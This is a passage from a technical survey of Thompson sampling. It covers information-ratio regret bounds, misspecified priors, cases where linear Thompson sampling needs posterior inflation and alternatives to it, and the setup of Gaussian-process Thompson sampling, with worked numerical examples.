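The regret of a UCB method splits up similarly, but only for the bound that the method uses, and a loose bound makes it explore too much. For Thompson sampling the identity holds for every possible $U_t$, so the theorist can choose the most convenient one afterwards, and the algorithm never computes it. Avoiding that computation matters in practice when the actions are the points of a polytope and rewards are linear, because maximising the usual upper confidence bound is then NP-hard, whereas Thompson sampling only has to solve a linear programme.

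For $K$ arms with rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy take each arm's average reward plus $\sqrt{(2+6\ln T)/n_a}$. At the $n$th play of an arm this margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the margins over $N_a$ plays add up to at most a multiple of $\sqrt{N_a}$. The total over all arms is largest when the learner plays them equally often, which gives

$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le 2K + 4\sqrt{KT(2+6\ln T)}.$$

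The order of growth is good, but for 10 arms and 10,000 rounds the bound is about 9,592, barely below the maximum possible loss of 10,000. Bubeck and Liu get a bound of $14\sqrt{KT}$, about 4,427 in this example, by putting a tighter score into the same identity. Their score adds $\sqrt{\ln^+(T/(Kn_a))/n_a}$ to the average, the same form that Jin and colleagues later used to cap each arm's draw. Bubeck and Liu use the formula only in the proof, and the algorithm is ordinary Thompson sampling. Their bound is consistent with the result that the Gaussian version loses $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ on some problems, because a learner whose prior was concentrated on those problems would have a different posterior and make different choices.

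### Regret per unit of information

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, dispensed with confidence bounds and compared regret with what the learner finds out. Let $p_a$ be the current probability that arm $a$ is best. The entropy

$$H(a^*) = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

measures the learner's uncertainty about which arm is best. It is 0 when the learner is sure and $\ln K$ when all arms are equally likely. Each play lowers the entropy on average, and the expected reduction in round $t$ is the information gain $I_t$. The information ratio is

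$$\Gamma_t = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_t[f(a^*) - f(a_t)]\big)^2}{I_t},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the expectation given the data so far. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes it as roughly a cost per bit of information about the best action.

In the example with arms A and B, the expected regret of the next round is 0.127. If the learner plays B, the probability that B is best moves from 1/3 to 11/21 or 1/7, and the entropy falls by 0.085 on average. If it plays A, the probability moves to 2/7 or 3/7, and the entropy falls by 0.010 on average. The information gain, weighted by how often the learner plays each arm, is 0.035, so the ratio is $0.127^2/0.035 \approx 0.46$.

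Suppose the ratio never exceeds some number $\Gamma$. The expected regret of round $t$ is then at most $\sqrt{\Gamma I_t}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of $T$ square roots is at most $\sqrt{T}$ times the square root of the sum. And the information gains cannot add up to more than the initial entropy, since the learner cannot remove more uncertainty than it had. Therefore

$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le \sqrt{\Gamma\, H(a^*)\, T}.$$

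It remains to bound the ratio. Let $m_a$ be the expected reward of arm $a$ given the data, and let $m_{a|b}$ be what that expectation would become if the learner also knew that arm $b$ was best. By probability matching, the expected regret of the round is $\sum_a p_a(m_{a|a} - m_a)$. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, which bounds a difference in means by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives

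$$I_t \ge 2\sum_{a,b} p_a p_b\,(m_{a|b} - m_a)^2 \ge 2\sum_a p_a^2\,(m_{a|a} - m_a)^2.$$

The square of a sum of $K$ terms is at most $K$ times the sum of their squares, so the squared regret is at most $K/2$ times $I_t$. The ratio for $K$ arms is therefore at most $K/2$. For two arms this bound is 1, and the ratio just calculated was 0.46.

If expected rewards are linear in $d$ known features, the differences $m_{a|b} - m_a$ form a $K \times K$ table of rank at most $d$. An analogous inequality for matrices then replaces $K$ with $d$, so the ratio is at most $d/2$. If every play reveals the reward every arm would have given, the ratio is at most 1/2 for any number of arms. The ratio therefore reflects how much one action reveals about the others, and the learner benefits from that information without any change to the algorithm.

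Now take 10 arms, 10,000 rounds, rewards between 0 and 1, and a prior under which each arm is equally likely to be best. The entropy is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, and the bound is

$$\sqrt{5 \times 2.30 \times 10{,}000} \approx 339.$$

This is about a thirteenth of the 4,427 from Bubeck and Liu. Their bound has no logarithm, but it has such a large constant that it is smaller only when $\ln K$ exceeds 392, which requires about $10^{170}$ arms.

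A better-informed prior lowers the bound. If one arm has a 91% chance of being best and the other nine have 1% each, the entropy is 0.50 and the bound falls to 158. Linear structure has a larger effect. With 1,024 actions built from ten on-or-off features, the bound is about 589, compared with 5,957 if the actions were unrelated.

Bubeck and Liu also found a prior under which regret stays bounded. There are two arms, and the learner knows the mean of the better arm and the gap $\Delta$ but not which arm is which. Regret is then at most $\Delta + 578/\Delta$ over any horizon, whichever arm is better. Every play of one arm is also evidence about the other, so after an unlucky start the learner can discover which arm is better even while playing the worse one. The constant is again large, and for $\Delta = 0.1$ the bound is about 5,780.

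### Many actions and logistic rewards

The entropy of the best action can grow without limit as the number of actions grows, and it is typically infinite when actions form a continuum. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) shows that when similar parameters give similar rewards, a learner can achieve low regret by learning only a coarse version of the parameter, which has finite entropy.

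A similar idea works for logistic rewards. In a logistic bandit, action $a$ succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\langle a,\theta\rangle}},$$

where $\langle a,\theta\rangle$ is the inner product of the action's features with an unknown parameter, both of length at most 1, and $\beta$ sets the steepness. Human comparisons produce data of this kind. If utility is linear in features, the Bradley–Terry model makes each choice between two outputs a logistic observation of the difference between their features. The regret is different, however, because a logistic bandit's reward is the success itself, while a rater's choice is only evidence about utility.

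Until recently, nearly all regret bounds for logistic bandits contained a factor of $e^\beta$, which is about 22,000 for $\beta = 10$. The factor comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve, where large differences in $\langle a,\theta\rangle$ barely change the success rate. Such a factor is implausible, because a steeper curve (larger $\beta$) also separates good actions from bad ones more sharply. Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues proved in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) that the information ratio is at most $\tfrac92 d/\alpha^2$ for every $\beta$. Here $\alpha$ is the largest inner product that any available action achieves with the least favourable parameter. It equals 1 if all parameters have length 1 and the learner can always play the action that points in the same direction.

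They then round the parameter to the nearest point on a grid of resolution $\varepsilon$. Moving the parameter by $\varepsilon$ changes the log-probability of any outcome by at most $\beta\varepsilon$, so rounding hides at most $\beta\varepsilon$ of information per round. The regret is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\Gamma T\,\big(H(\theta_\varepsilon) + \beta\varepsilon T\big)},$$

where $\theta_\varepsilon$ is the rounded parameter. About $(1+2/\varepsilon)^d$ grid points are enough, so the entropy is at most $d\ln(1+2/\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = d/(\beta T)$, the rounding term is only $d$, and the regret is of order $(d/\alpha)\sqrt{T\ln(\beta T/d)}$.

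For $d = 10$, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 10$ and 10,000 rounds, the bound, including its constants, is about 7,000. That is a weak guarantee at this horizon, but raising $\beta$ to 100 increases the bound by only 10%. Gouverneur and colleagues also found an error in a 2019 attempt by Dong and others. That analysis bounded the information ratio of ordinary Thompson sampling, but the theorem it relied on required a bound for a compressed version of the algorithm.

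*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, 2026) extends the method to actions that return several rewards at once. One action dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If the learner loses 1 each time it plays a dominated action, it needs to learn the set $S^*$ of undominated actions, and the entropy of that set replaces the entropy of the best arm. The paper's version of Thompson sampling, which also explores at random at a rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, has Bayesian regret of at most $(2 + 2H(S^*)/\kappa)\sqrt{T}$. This bound requires that the rewards always distinguish rival candidates for $S^*$ to a degree of at least $\kappa$. If the loss instead depends on how far an action falls short, knowing $S^*$ is generally not enough, because different reward functions can share the same undominated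 set, so the analysis has to track information about the reward function itself.

### What a wrong prior costs

Probability matching fails if $f$ comes from a different distribution from the learner's prior. Russo and Van Roy's paper on confidence bounds gives the simplest correction. If the true distribution gives every set of functions at most $c$ times its probability under the learner's prior, Bayesian regret is at most $c$ times what it would be if the prior were right. With $c = 3$, the bound of 339 becomes about 1,020. If the prior gives zero probability to a set of functions that has positive probability under the true distribution, $c$ is infinite and the bound is useless.

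*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) compares Thompson sampling under a wrong prior with the same algorithm under the right one. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the total variation distance between the priors, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of reward functions. If the arms' expected rewards differ by at most 1, the wrong prior lowers total reward over $T$ rounds by at most $2T^2\varepsilon$ on average. The bound holds because the two versions would choose differently in each round with probability at most $2\varepsilon$ on average. They therefore diverge within $T$ rounds with probability at most $2T\varepsilon$, and diverging can lower the total reward by up to $T$.

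For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the limit is 0.2 over 10 rounds and 20 over 100 rounds, and beyond 500 rounds it exceeds the largest possible loss. The bound therefore suits short tasks, such as recommending a few articles to a new visitor. Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed priors for which the loss is about $T^2\varepsilon/2$, so the $T^2$ in the bound cannot be removed in general. Their construction needs many more arms than rounds.

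A later bound is more useful over long horizons. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, consider an imaginary world in which the learner's prior is correct. In that world the usual information-ratio bound holds. Moving any policy from the imaginary world to the real one changes its expected regret per round by no more than the total variation distance between the two. If the arms are independent and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and assumed priors for a single arm, then

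$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 K T\ln K} + T\sqrt{\tfrac12 K D}.$$

With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the penalty for the wrong prior is about 71 if $D = 0.00001$ and 707 if $D = 0.001$. The lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues does not contradict this, because with many more arms than rounds the first term alone exceeds $T$. Cai and colleagues prove their result for learners whose prior is implicit in a sequence model, such as a neural network trained to predict the outcomes of past tasks. The penalty then depends on how much worse the model predicts than the best possible predictor.

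The penalty grows in proportion to $T$, so the average loss per round need not vanish. More data usually corrects a poor prior, but Thompson sampling rarely plays an arm that the prior wrongly rates as poor, so it collects almost no data to correct the mistake. Cai and colleagues give an example in which a slightly wrong prior leaves a constant loss per round. Avoiding arms that the prior rates as poor is also why a good prior helps. Cai and colleagues show that, with a correct prior, each arm whose chance of being best is below $1/T$ adds at most 1 to the total regret. With 1,000 articles, 10,000 rounds and a prior that leaves 20 articles in contention on average, their bound is about 1,800, compared with 5,900 without this screening.

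### One reward function at a time

Even when the prior is correct, the guarantee only bounds regret on average over the prior. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) describes the extreme case of a prior that puts all its weight on a single model. Thompson sampling then has zero Bayesian regret, because it always plays that model's best arm and the average ignores every other model.

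A less extreme example is based on a problem from their paper. A safe arm succeeds half the time. A risky arm has a success rate of either 0.535 or 0.465, and the prior gives the higher rate a probability of 1%. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner picks the worse arm in at most about 2% of rounds on average and loses 0.035 expected successes each time, so its Bayesian regret is at most about 7.

Suppose the risky arm is better, with a rate of 0.535. The learner starts by playing it about once in 100 rounds, and it learns nothing about it from the safe arm. If the rate were 0.465, the learner would play the risky arm at most 100 times on average. That is too few plays to distinguish the two rates reliably, which limits how differently the learner can behave in the two cases. By Pinsker's inequality, it still plays the safe arm in at least 29% of rounds when the risky arm is better, so its expected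 regret is at least 100.

For two arms and two candidate models, Liu and Li proved that the worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{T/p}$ when the true model has a small prior probability $p$, and of order $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ when $p$ is close to 1. The logarithmic bounds for fixed success rates are compatible with this because they keep the reward function fixed as $T$ grows, whereas in Liu and Li's hardest problems the gap between the arms shrinks. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes that the standard bounds for fixed reward functions assume diffuse priors, which ensure the learner tries every arm often enough.

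Symmetry can make average and worst-case regret equal. Russo and Van Roy describe a problem with linear rewards in which the parameter is equally likely to point in any direction and the available actions form a ball, which is also the same in every direction. Thompson sampling then has the same expected regret for every parameter, so a bound on Bayesian regret also bounds worst-case regret. Most priors have no such symmetry, so a useful guarantee for a fixed reward function needs its own proof.

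## When does Thompson sampling need extra exploration?

For independent arms, Thompson sampling has good worst-case guarantees without modification, but this is not true in general when actions share information. The standard example is the linear bandit, in which each action $a$ is a vector of $d$ features and has expected reward $f(a) = \langle a, \theta^*\rangle$ for an unknown parameter $\theta^*$. Because all actions share $\theta^*$, errors in measuring some actions can make another look bad, and the learner may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

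### Sampling with linear rewards

The usual version of the algorithm assumes that the components of $\theta^*$ have independent standard normal priors and that the noise in the rewards is normal with variance 1. The posterior is then normal too, with a mean $\hat\theta_t$ that starts at zero and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$ that starts as the identity. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw $\tilde\theta_t$ from the normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$.
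2. Play the available action $a_t$ that maximises $\langle a, \tilde\theta_t\rangle$.
3. Observe the reward $r_t$, then set $\Sigma_{t+1}^{-1} = \Sigma_t^{-1} + a_t a_t^\top$ and $\hat\theta_{t+1} = \Sigma_{t+1}\big(\Sigma_t^{-1}\hat\theta_t + a_t r_t\big)$.

Thompson sampling's regret, averaged over a correct prior, is of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. No algorithm can improve on that rate for every linear problem, and UCB methods reach it even in the worst case. The general worst-case bound for Thompson sampling is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, which is ten times larger when $d = 100$. Agrawal and Goyal proved it in 2013, and Marc Abeille and Alessandro Lazaric found another proof in 2017. Both proofs apply to a modified algorithm that samples from a distribution about $\sqrt d$ times as wide as the posterior, a change called posterior inflation.

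The factor $\sqrt d$ is roughly the distance from the estimate to the truth in posterior standard deviations, since the estimate is typically off by about 1 in each of $d$ directions. A random draw lies about as far from the estimate but in a random direction, so it moves only about 1 along any direction fixed beforehand. If the best action points from the estimate towards the truth, the learner underrates it by about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations, and a draw makes up the shortfall with probability roughly $e^{-d/2}$. If the draws are $\sqrt d$ times as wide, the shortfall is only one of their standard deviations, and about 16% of draws cover it.

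A bound from Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, shows the trade-off. Suppose that the estimate lies within $\rho$ posterior standard deviations of the truth, and that the algorithm widens its draws by a factor $\iota$. Suppose also that each draw is optimistic with probability at least $p$, meaning that the best reward it promises is at least as high as the true best reward. Then regret is at most of order

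$$\rho\,\iota\,\sqrt{dT/p},$$

up to logarithms. Here $\rho$ is about $\sqrt d$. Without inflation, $\iota = 1$ and the bound is $d\sqrt{T/p}$, which is useless if $p$ is exponentially small. With $\iota = \sqrt d$, $p$ is a constant, but the bound is $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$.

### A good action that the learner does not try

A weak bound could reflect a weak proof, and for several years nobody knew whether Thompson sampling needed the inflation. Hamidi and Bayati showed that it sometimes does. In their simplest example, a learner with a correct prior and noise model first measures each of the $d$ components of $\theta^*$ once. Its estimate $\hat\theta$ and unknown error $E = \theta^* - \hat\theta$ are then independent vectors whose components each have variance 1/2.

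In every later round, the learner chooses between two actions. One is the zero vector, which has an expected reward of 0 whatever $\theta^*$ is, so playing it reveals nothing. The other is

$$a = \frac{2E - \hat\theta}{\sqrt d}.$$

In high dimensions, two independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of $\hat\theta$ and $E$ is negligible. The learner's estimate of the reward of $a$ is therefore about $-\|\hat\theta\|^2/\sqrt d \approx -\sqrt d/2$. The true expected reward of $a$ also includes $2\|E\|^2/\sqrt d \approx \sqrt d$, which brings it to about $+\sqrt d/2$. The learner should always play $a$, but it does so only if the random draw raises its estimate above zero. The draw changes that estimate by about 1.1, however large $d$ is.

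With $d = 100$, the learner estimates the reward of $a$ at about $-5$, but the true reward is about $+5$. In each round, the learner draws from the posterior and chooses $a$ with a probability of about four in a million, so it waits about 260,000 rounds on average and incurs regret of about 5 in each. With $d = 400$, the average wait is about $5\times10^{18}$ rounds. The probability of choosing $a$ stays the same during the wait because playing the zero action does not change the posterior. Regret therefore grows linearly for a number of rounds that is exponential in $d$.

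This is consistent with the Bayesian guarantee, whose proofs assume that the set of available actions carries no information about $\theta^*$ beyond what the learner has seen. That assumption fails here because whoever offered the action $a$ had to know the error $E$. Hamidi and Bayati suggest that a company with more data than a rival marketplace could exploit this weakness by taking part in that marketplace through intermediaries and disrupting the rival's experiments.

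### A slightly wrong model

The failure can occur without an adversary. Hamidi and Bayati fix all the action sets in advance and instead give the learner a wrong variance. The true prior variance is $\sigma^2$ and the true noise variance is $\tau^2$, but the learner assumes both are 1.

The most surprising case is $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = 0$, where the rewards have no noise at all. Take two components of $\theta^*$. The learner measures each once, then chooses one of them to measure again. It expects noise, so after one reading of $r$ it estimates $r/2$, and after a second identical reading it estimates $2r/3$. It tends to choose the component that looks larger. Large values therefore move closer to the truth, while small ones stay at half their size, and the sum of the two estimates comes out too high on average. For general variances, the average of that sum is

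$$\frac{\sigma^2-\tau^2}{6\sqrt{\pi(\sigma^2+\tau^2+2)}},$$

although the true average is zero. The bias disappears only when $\sigma = \tau$. In the noiseless case it is 0.054, which is small.

If we repeat this with $n$ separate pairs and then offer the learner a permanent choice between the zero action and an action whose $2n$ components all equal $-1/\sqrt n$, the second action is actually better half the time. But the small biases add up, so the learner's estimate of its reward averages $-0.054\sqrt n$, while a draw still moves that estimate by only about 0.9. When the estimate is at its average value, the learner tries the second action about once in 33 rounds with 1,000 pairs, and about once in 700 million rounds with 10,000 pairs. The bias is mild, so this example needs thousands of features to do serious damage, but the learner fails even though the data are better than it assumed.

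A wrong prior mean does damage sooner, and does so even with a fixed action set. Let $\theta^*$ have $3n$ components, each drawn from a distribution with mean 1, while the learner's prior mean is 0. The learner can play the zero action, an action $a'$ with $-1/\sqrt n$ in the first $n$ components, or an action $a$ that also has $+1/\sqrt n$ in the other $2n$. The expected rewards are about $-\sqrt n$ for $a'$ and $+\sqrt n$ for $a$. With probability 1/4 the learner plays $a'$ first and gets a very low reward. It attributes this to the components that the two actions share, so it now expects about $-\sqrt n/2$ from both. With 300 components, it then takes about 1,300 rounds to try $a$, losing 10 per round. With 1,200 components, it takes about 8 billion rounds. Each component is typically only one standard deviation from its prior mean, which is unsurprising on its own, but the learner does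 badly because all the components are off in the same direction.

UCB methods avoid this failure because they consider every parameter in a confidence region, including the one that makes the neglected action look best, so they don't depend on a random draw landing near it.

### Why curved action sets are safe

In all these examples, the learner gains no information from one of the actions but plays it for a wide range of draws. Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, studied action sets without such an action. Their sets, which include balls and ellipsoids, contain the origin in their interior and are smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means that the boundary has no corners or flat pieces. They proved that unmodified Thompson sampling has worst-case regret of order $d\sqrt T\ln T$ on these sets.

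A rough calculation for the unit ball shows why. Let $L$ be the length of $\theta^*$, and let $v$ be the posterior variance in some direction perpendicular to it. The best action under a draw is the draw itself, rescaled to length 1. When the draw wobbles by $\sqrt v$ in the chosen direction, the action moves by about $\sqrt v/L$ in the same direction, and the learner measures that direction a little. Each round adds about $v/L^2$ to the precision $1/v$, which therefore grows like $\sqrt{2t}/L$. Because the ball is curved, a small error in the angle of the action costs only $L/2$ times its square. Summed over the $d-1$ perpendicular directions, and counting both the error in the estimate and the wobble of the draw, the loss per round is about

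$$\frac{(d-1)\,v}{L} \approx \frac{d-1}{\sqrt{2t}},$$

and the total over $T$ rounds is about $(d-1)\sqrt{2T}$.

This argument works even if no draw is optimistic. Earlier proofs counted only what the learner gains from optimistic draws, which is why they needed inflation. Abeille and colleagues also count what it gains from all the others. Draws also vary most in the directions the learner knows least about, so the exploration goes where it is most useful. This mechanism fails when the only actions are zero and one other, because every draw that rates the other action below zero leads the learner to play zero, which is uninformative.

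Their theorem holds for every $\theta^*$ up to a given length and for any noise with light enough tails, so the wrong variances that caused the earlier failure do not matter on these sets. But the bound grows with a constant that measures how unevenly the set curves. This constant is 1 for the ordinary ball. For the set of vectors with $\sum_i |x_i|^q \le 1$, suitably rescaled, it is 10 at both $q = 1.1$ and $q = 11$, and it grows without limit as the set approaches a polytope. The theorem does not cover finite lists of actions, which most applications have. Abeille and colleagues leave open which action sets allow the better rate.

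Experiments suggest that the plain method often does well outside these sets too. In *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations*, Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári (2026) ran it for 250,000 rounds with 15 to 25 features. On the unit ball, its regret grew roughly in proportion to $d$, as the theory predicts. On a shortest-path problem, where the routes form a finite set, its regret grew at a rate closer to $d^{3/2}$. Even there, it was much lower than that of the inflated versions. Inflation protects against rare failures, but on ordinary problems it adds regret and the protection isn't needed.

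### Ways to add exploration

Variance inflation has a Bayesian interpretation. In *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026) raise the likelihood of the data to a power $\alpha$ below 1 before applying Bayes' rule, a step called tempering. Each observation then counts as a fraction $\alpha$ of an observation. With normal rewards and plenty of data, this multiplies the posterior variance by about $1/\alpha$, so $\alpha = 1/d$ widens the standard deviation by $\sqrt d$. They prove a regret bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T\ln T$ for a broad class of priors and rewards, including cases where the posterior is not normal. If $\alpha$ stays fixed as $d$ grows, their bound becomes exponential in $d$.

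Jaiswal and colleagues also show that tempering can actually increase regret by the extra factor. Let an action be any vector with components between $-1$ and 1, and let each component of $\theta^*$ be either $\sqrt{d/T}$ or $-\sqrt{d/T}$. The best action matches every sign, and each wrong sign adds $2\sqrt{d/T}$ to that round's regret. With $\alpha = 1/d$, the learner discounts its data so heavily that, even at the end of a long run, it samples each component from a distribution whose mean is only about one standard deviation from zero. It therefore gets each sign wrong at least about 16% of the time, which adds up to regret of about $0.3\,d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ over $d$ components and $T$ rounds. Without tempering, the mean could be as far as $\sqrt d$ standard deviations from zero.

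Thompson sampling sometimes needs less inflation. Full inflation guards against a best action that points along the estimation error. This rarely happens when the available actions change from round to round so that the best one points in many different directions. Hamidi and Bayati prove that a constant amount of inflation (up to logarithms) is then enough, as long as the posterior is not much wider in one direction than in the others. Their algorithm monitors the ratio of the largest posterior variance to the average one and returns to full inflation when the ratio gets too high. In a simulation with 50 features and 100 random actions per round, the ratio settled close to 1, and the regret was much closer to that of the plain method than to that of full inflation. *Toward Better Use of Data in Linear Bandits* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) also shows that when the best action is usually ahead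 by a clear margin, the regret of inflated Thompson sampling grows only as a power of $\ln T$.

Another approach is to favour reward functions that predict high rewards. Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, motivates it with a problem that has two actions and $N$ candidate reward functions, all equally likely under the prior. Every candidate gives action 1 a reward of 0.5. The true one gives action 2 a reward of 1, while all the others give it at most 0.4. Standard Thompson sampling tries action 2 only when it draws the true function. The probability of this stays at $1/N$ per round until it happens, because playing action 1 gives no information about which candidate is true. If $N$ and the number of rounds $T$ are both one million, the expected regret is more than 300,000.

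Zhang replaces the usual squared error of a candidate $\theta$ in round $t$ with

$$L_t(\theta) = \eta\,\big(f_\theta(a_t) - r_t\big)^2 - \lambda \min\!\big(b,\ \max_a f_\theta(a)\big),$$

and weights each candidate by its prior probability times $e^{-\sum_t L_t(\theta)}$. The first term measures how well the candidate predicts the rewards, with $\eta$ setting how much that counts. The second is a bonus, capped at $\lambda b$, for the highest reward that the candidate promises. In the example, the true function promises 1 and the others promise 0.5, so each round multiplies its relative weight by $e^{\lambda/2}$. With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt T = 0.001$, the learner typically tries action 2 within about 12,000 rounds, at a cost of about 6,000.

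For linear bandits, this method has worst-case regret of order $d\sqrt{T\ln T}$, so it avoids the extra $\sqrt d$ on every bounded action set. Others have since adapted it to learning from comparisons. However, the new distribution is harder to sample from, because the bonus depends on a maximum over actions and so the distribution is not normal even when the ordinary posterior is. Zhang samples from it approximately with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which reaches the target distribution through many small random steps. Such approximations introduce their own errors.

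Kitamura and colleagues make a smaller change, which keeps the sampling easy. Inflated Thompson sampling adds a random term to each action's estimated reward, and that term can be positive or negative. Their Absolute Thompson Sampling uses its absolute value and plays the action that maximises

$$\langle a, \hat\theta_t\rangle + \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\beta_t\,\big|\langle a, \Sigma_t^{1/2}\xi_t\rangle\big|,$$

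where $\xi_t$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and $\beta_t$, of order $\sqrt d$ up to logarithms, is the usual width of a UCB confidence region. The learner only has to solve the problem once with $\xi_t$ and once with $-\xi_t$, then take the better answer. The absolute value of a standard normal number averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so for any fixed action the average bonus equals the UCB bonus. The method is therefore optimistic on average, and the proof no longer has to show that individual draws are optimistic often enough.

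The regret bound is still of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$. The average bonus matches UCB only for an action fixed before the draw, but the learner picks its action after seeing the draw and can choose one aligned with it. Kitamura and colleagues also propose taking the largest bonus over many random vectors and scaling it down to compensate. As the number of vectors grows, this rule approaches UCB. In their experiments with only $d$ vectors, regret grew about linearly in $d$, both on the ball and on the corners of a hypercube. They have no proof for any finite number of vectors, and the number needed might be exponential in $d$.

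### Extra exploration and confidence intervals

Inflation also has a benefit that regret does not measure. After an experiment, people often want a confidence interval for each arm's expected reward, and the textbook formula can fail on data from Thompson sampling. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, explain the problem with two equally good arms and noise of variance 1. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of plays so far, with $t = n_1 + n_2$, and let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the errors of the two averages in units of their standard errors. If the algorithm multiplies the variance of its draws by $s$, it plays arm 1 next with probability

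$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt s}\Big(\sqrt{n_2/t}\;W_1 - \sqrt{n_1/t}\;W_2\Big)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

Ordinary Thompson sampling has $s = 1$. The errors $W_1$ and $W_2$ do not shrink as data accumulate, so they keep affecting which arm the learner picks. If the expression in the large brackets equals 1, the learner picks arm 1 with probability 84%, compared with only 62% when $s = 10$. With $s = 1$, the proportion of plays given to each arm therefore depends on the same noise that enters the averages, and it need not settle at a fixed value. The usual proof that confidence intervals are valid requires this proportion to settle.

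Yan and Zhong prove that if $s$ grows with $T$, however slowly, arms tied for best end up with equal shares of the plays. The number of plays of each inferior arm also becomes predictable, at about $2s\ln(T/s)/\Delta_a^2$. The textbook confidence intervals then approach the correct coverage as $T$ grows, but the bound on regret increases by a factor of about $s$. Adding a UCB-style bonus to each arm's average, instead of widening the draws, has a similar effect. In simulations with six arms, three of them tied for best, $s = (1+\ln\ln T)^2$ brought the coverage of nominal 95% intervals close to 95%, and regret rose by less than the bound would suggest. The theorem is for a fixed number of independent arms and does not extend to linear rewards.

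## What changes when the prior over reward functions is a Gaussian process?

In a linear bandit, the learner can use a reward from one action to learn about the others because all rewards depend on the same $d$ parameters. A Gaussian process (GP) prior gives the same benefit without requiring linear rewards. The learner assumes only that similar actions tend to have similar expected rewards, and the prior specifies how similar. This is the usual model in Bayesian optimisation, the search for the maximum of an unknown function that is slow or expensive to evaluate. In that setting, an action is a point $x$ in a $d$-dimensional region. The point might represent the composition of an alloy or the settings of a training run, and each round is one experiment.

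### From kernel to posterior

Under a GP prior, the values of $f$ at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The kernel $k(x,x')$ is the covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. Below, the prior mean is zero and no point has a prior variance above 1. The squared-exponential kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the length scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which values stay strongly correlated. Functions drawn from this prior are extremely smooth, with derivatives of every order. Matérn kernels have a second parameter, $\nu$, which controls smoothness. With $\nu = 1/2$ the kernel is $\exp(-\|x-x'\|/\ell)$ and the functions are jagged, with no derivative almost anywhere. As $\nu$ grows, the kernel approaches the squared exponential. The linear kernel $x^\top x'$ gives back the linear bandit with a normal prior.

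Suppose the learner has played $x_1,\dots,x_t$ and received rewards $y = (y_1,\dots,y_t)$ with normal noise of variance $\lambda$. Let $K_t$ be the matrix of kernel values between the points played, and let $k_t(x)$ be the vector of kernel values between those points and $x$. The posterior is again a GP, with mean and variance

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

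The posterior covariance of two points has the same form as the variance, with $k(x,x')$ in place of $k(x,x)$ and $k_t(x')$ in place of the last $k_t(x)$. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of past rewards. The variance depends on where the learner has measured but not on the rewards it received. These formulas require numerical rewards with normal noise, so they do not hold exactly when the data are choices between two options.

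Gaussian process Thompson sampling (GP-TS) draws one function from this posterior and plays the point where that function is highest. If there are finitely many points, the draw is a vector of jointly normal numbers. On a continuum, the learner has to approximate the draw. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Takeno and Iwazaki, 2026), like most of the work below, leaves the approximation error out of the analysis.

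Take two points, $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, a squared-exponential kernel with $\ell = 1$, and a noise variance of 0.1. The prior correlation between the two values is $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$. The learner plays $x = 0$ and receives a reward of 1. The posterior means are then

$$\mu_1(0) = \frac{1}{1.1} \approx 0.909, \qquad \mu_1(1) = \frac{0.607}{1.1} \approx 0.551,$$

the variances are 0.091 and 0.666, and the covariance is 0.055. The difference $f(1) - f(0)$ therefore has mean $-0.358$ and variance $0.091 + 0.666 - 2\times0.055 \approx 0.646$, or a standard deviation of 0.804. GP-TS plays $x = 1$ if the drawn difference is positive, which has probability $\Phi(-0.358/0.804) \approx 0.33$.

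A greedy learner would play $x = 0$ again. A UCB learner that adds two standard deviations to each mean would score $x = 0$ at 1.51 and $x = 1$ at 2.18, so it would play $x = 1$. If GP-TS returns to $x = 0$ and keeps receiving rewards of 1, the probability of trying $x = 1$ barely changes and never falls below 31%, because even perfect knowledge of $f(0)$ leaves most of the uncertainty about $f(1)$.

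### How much can the learner find out?

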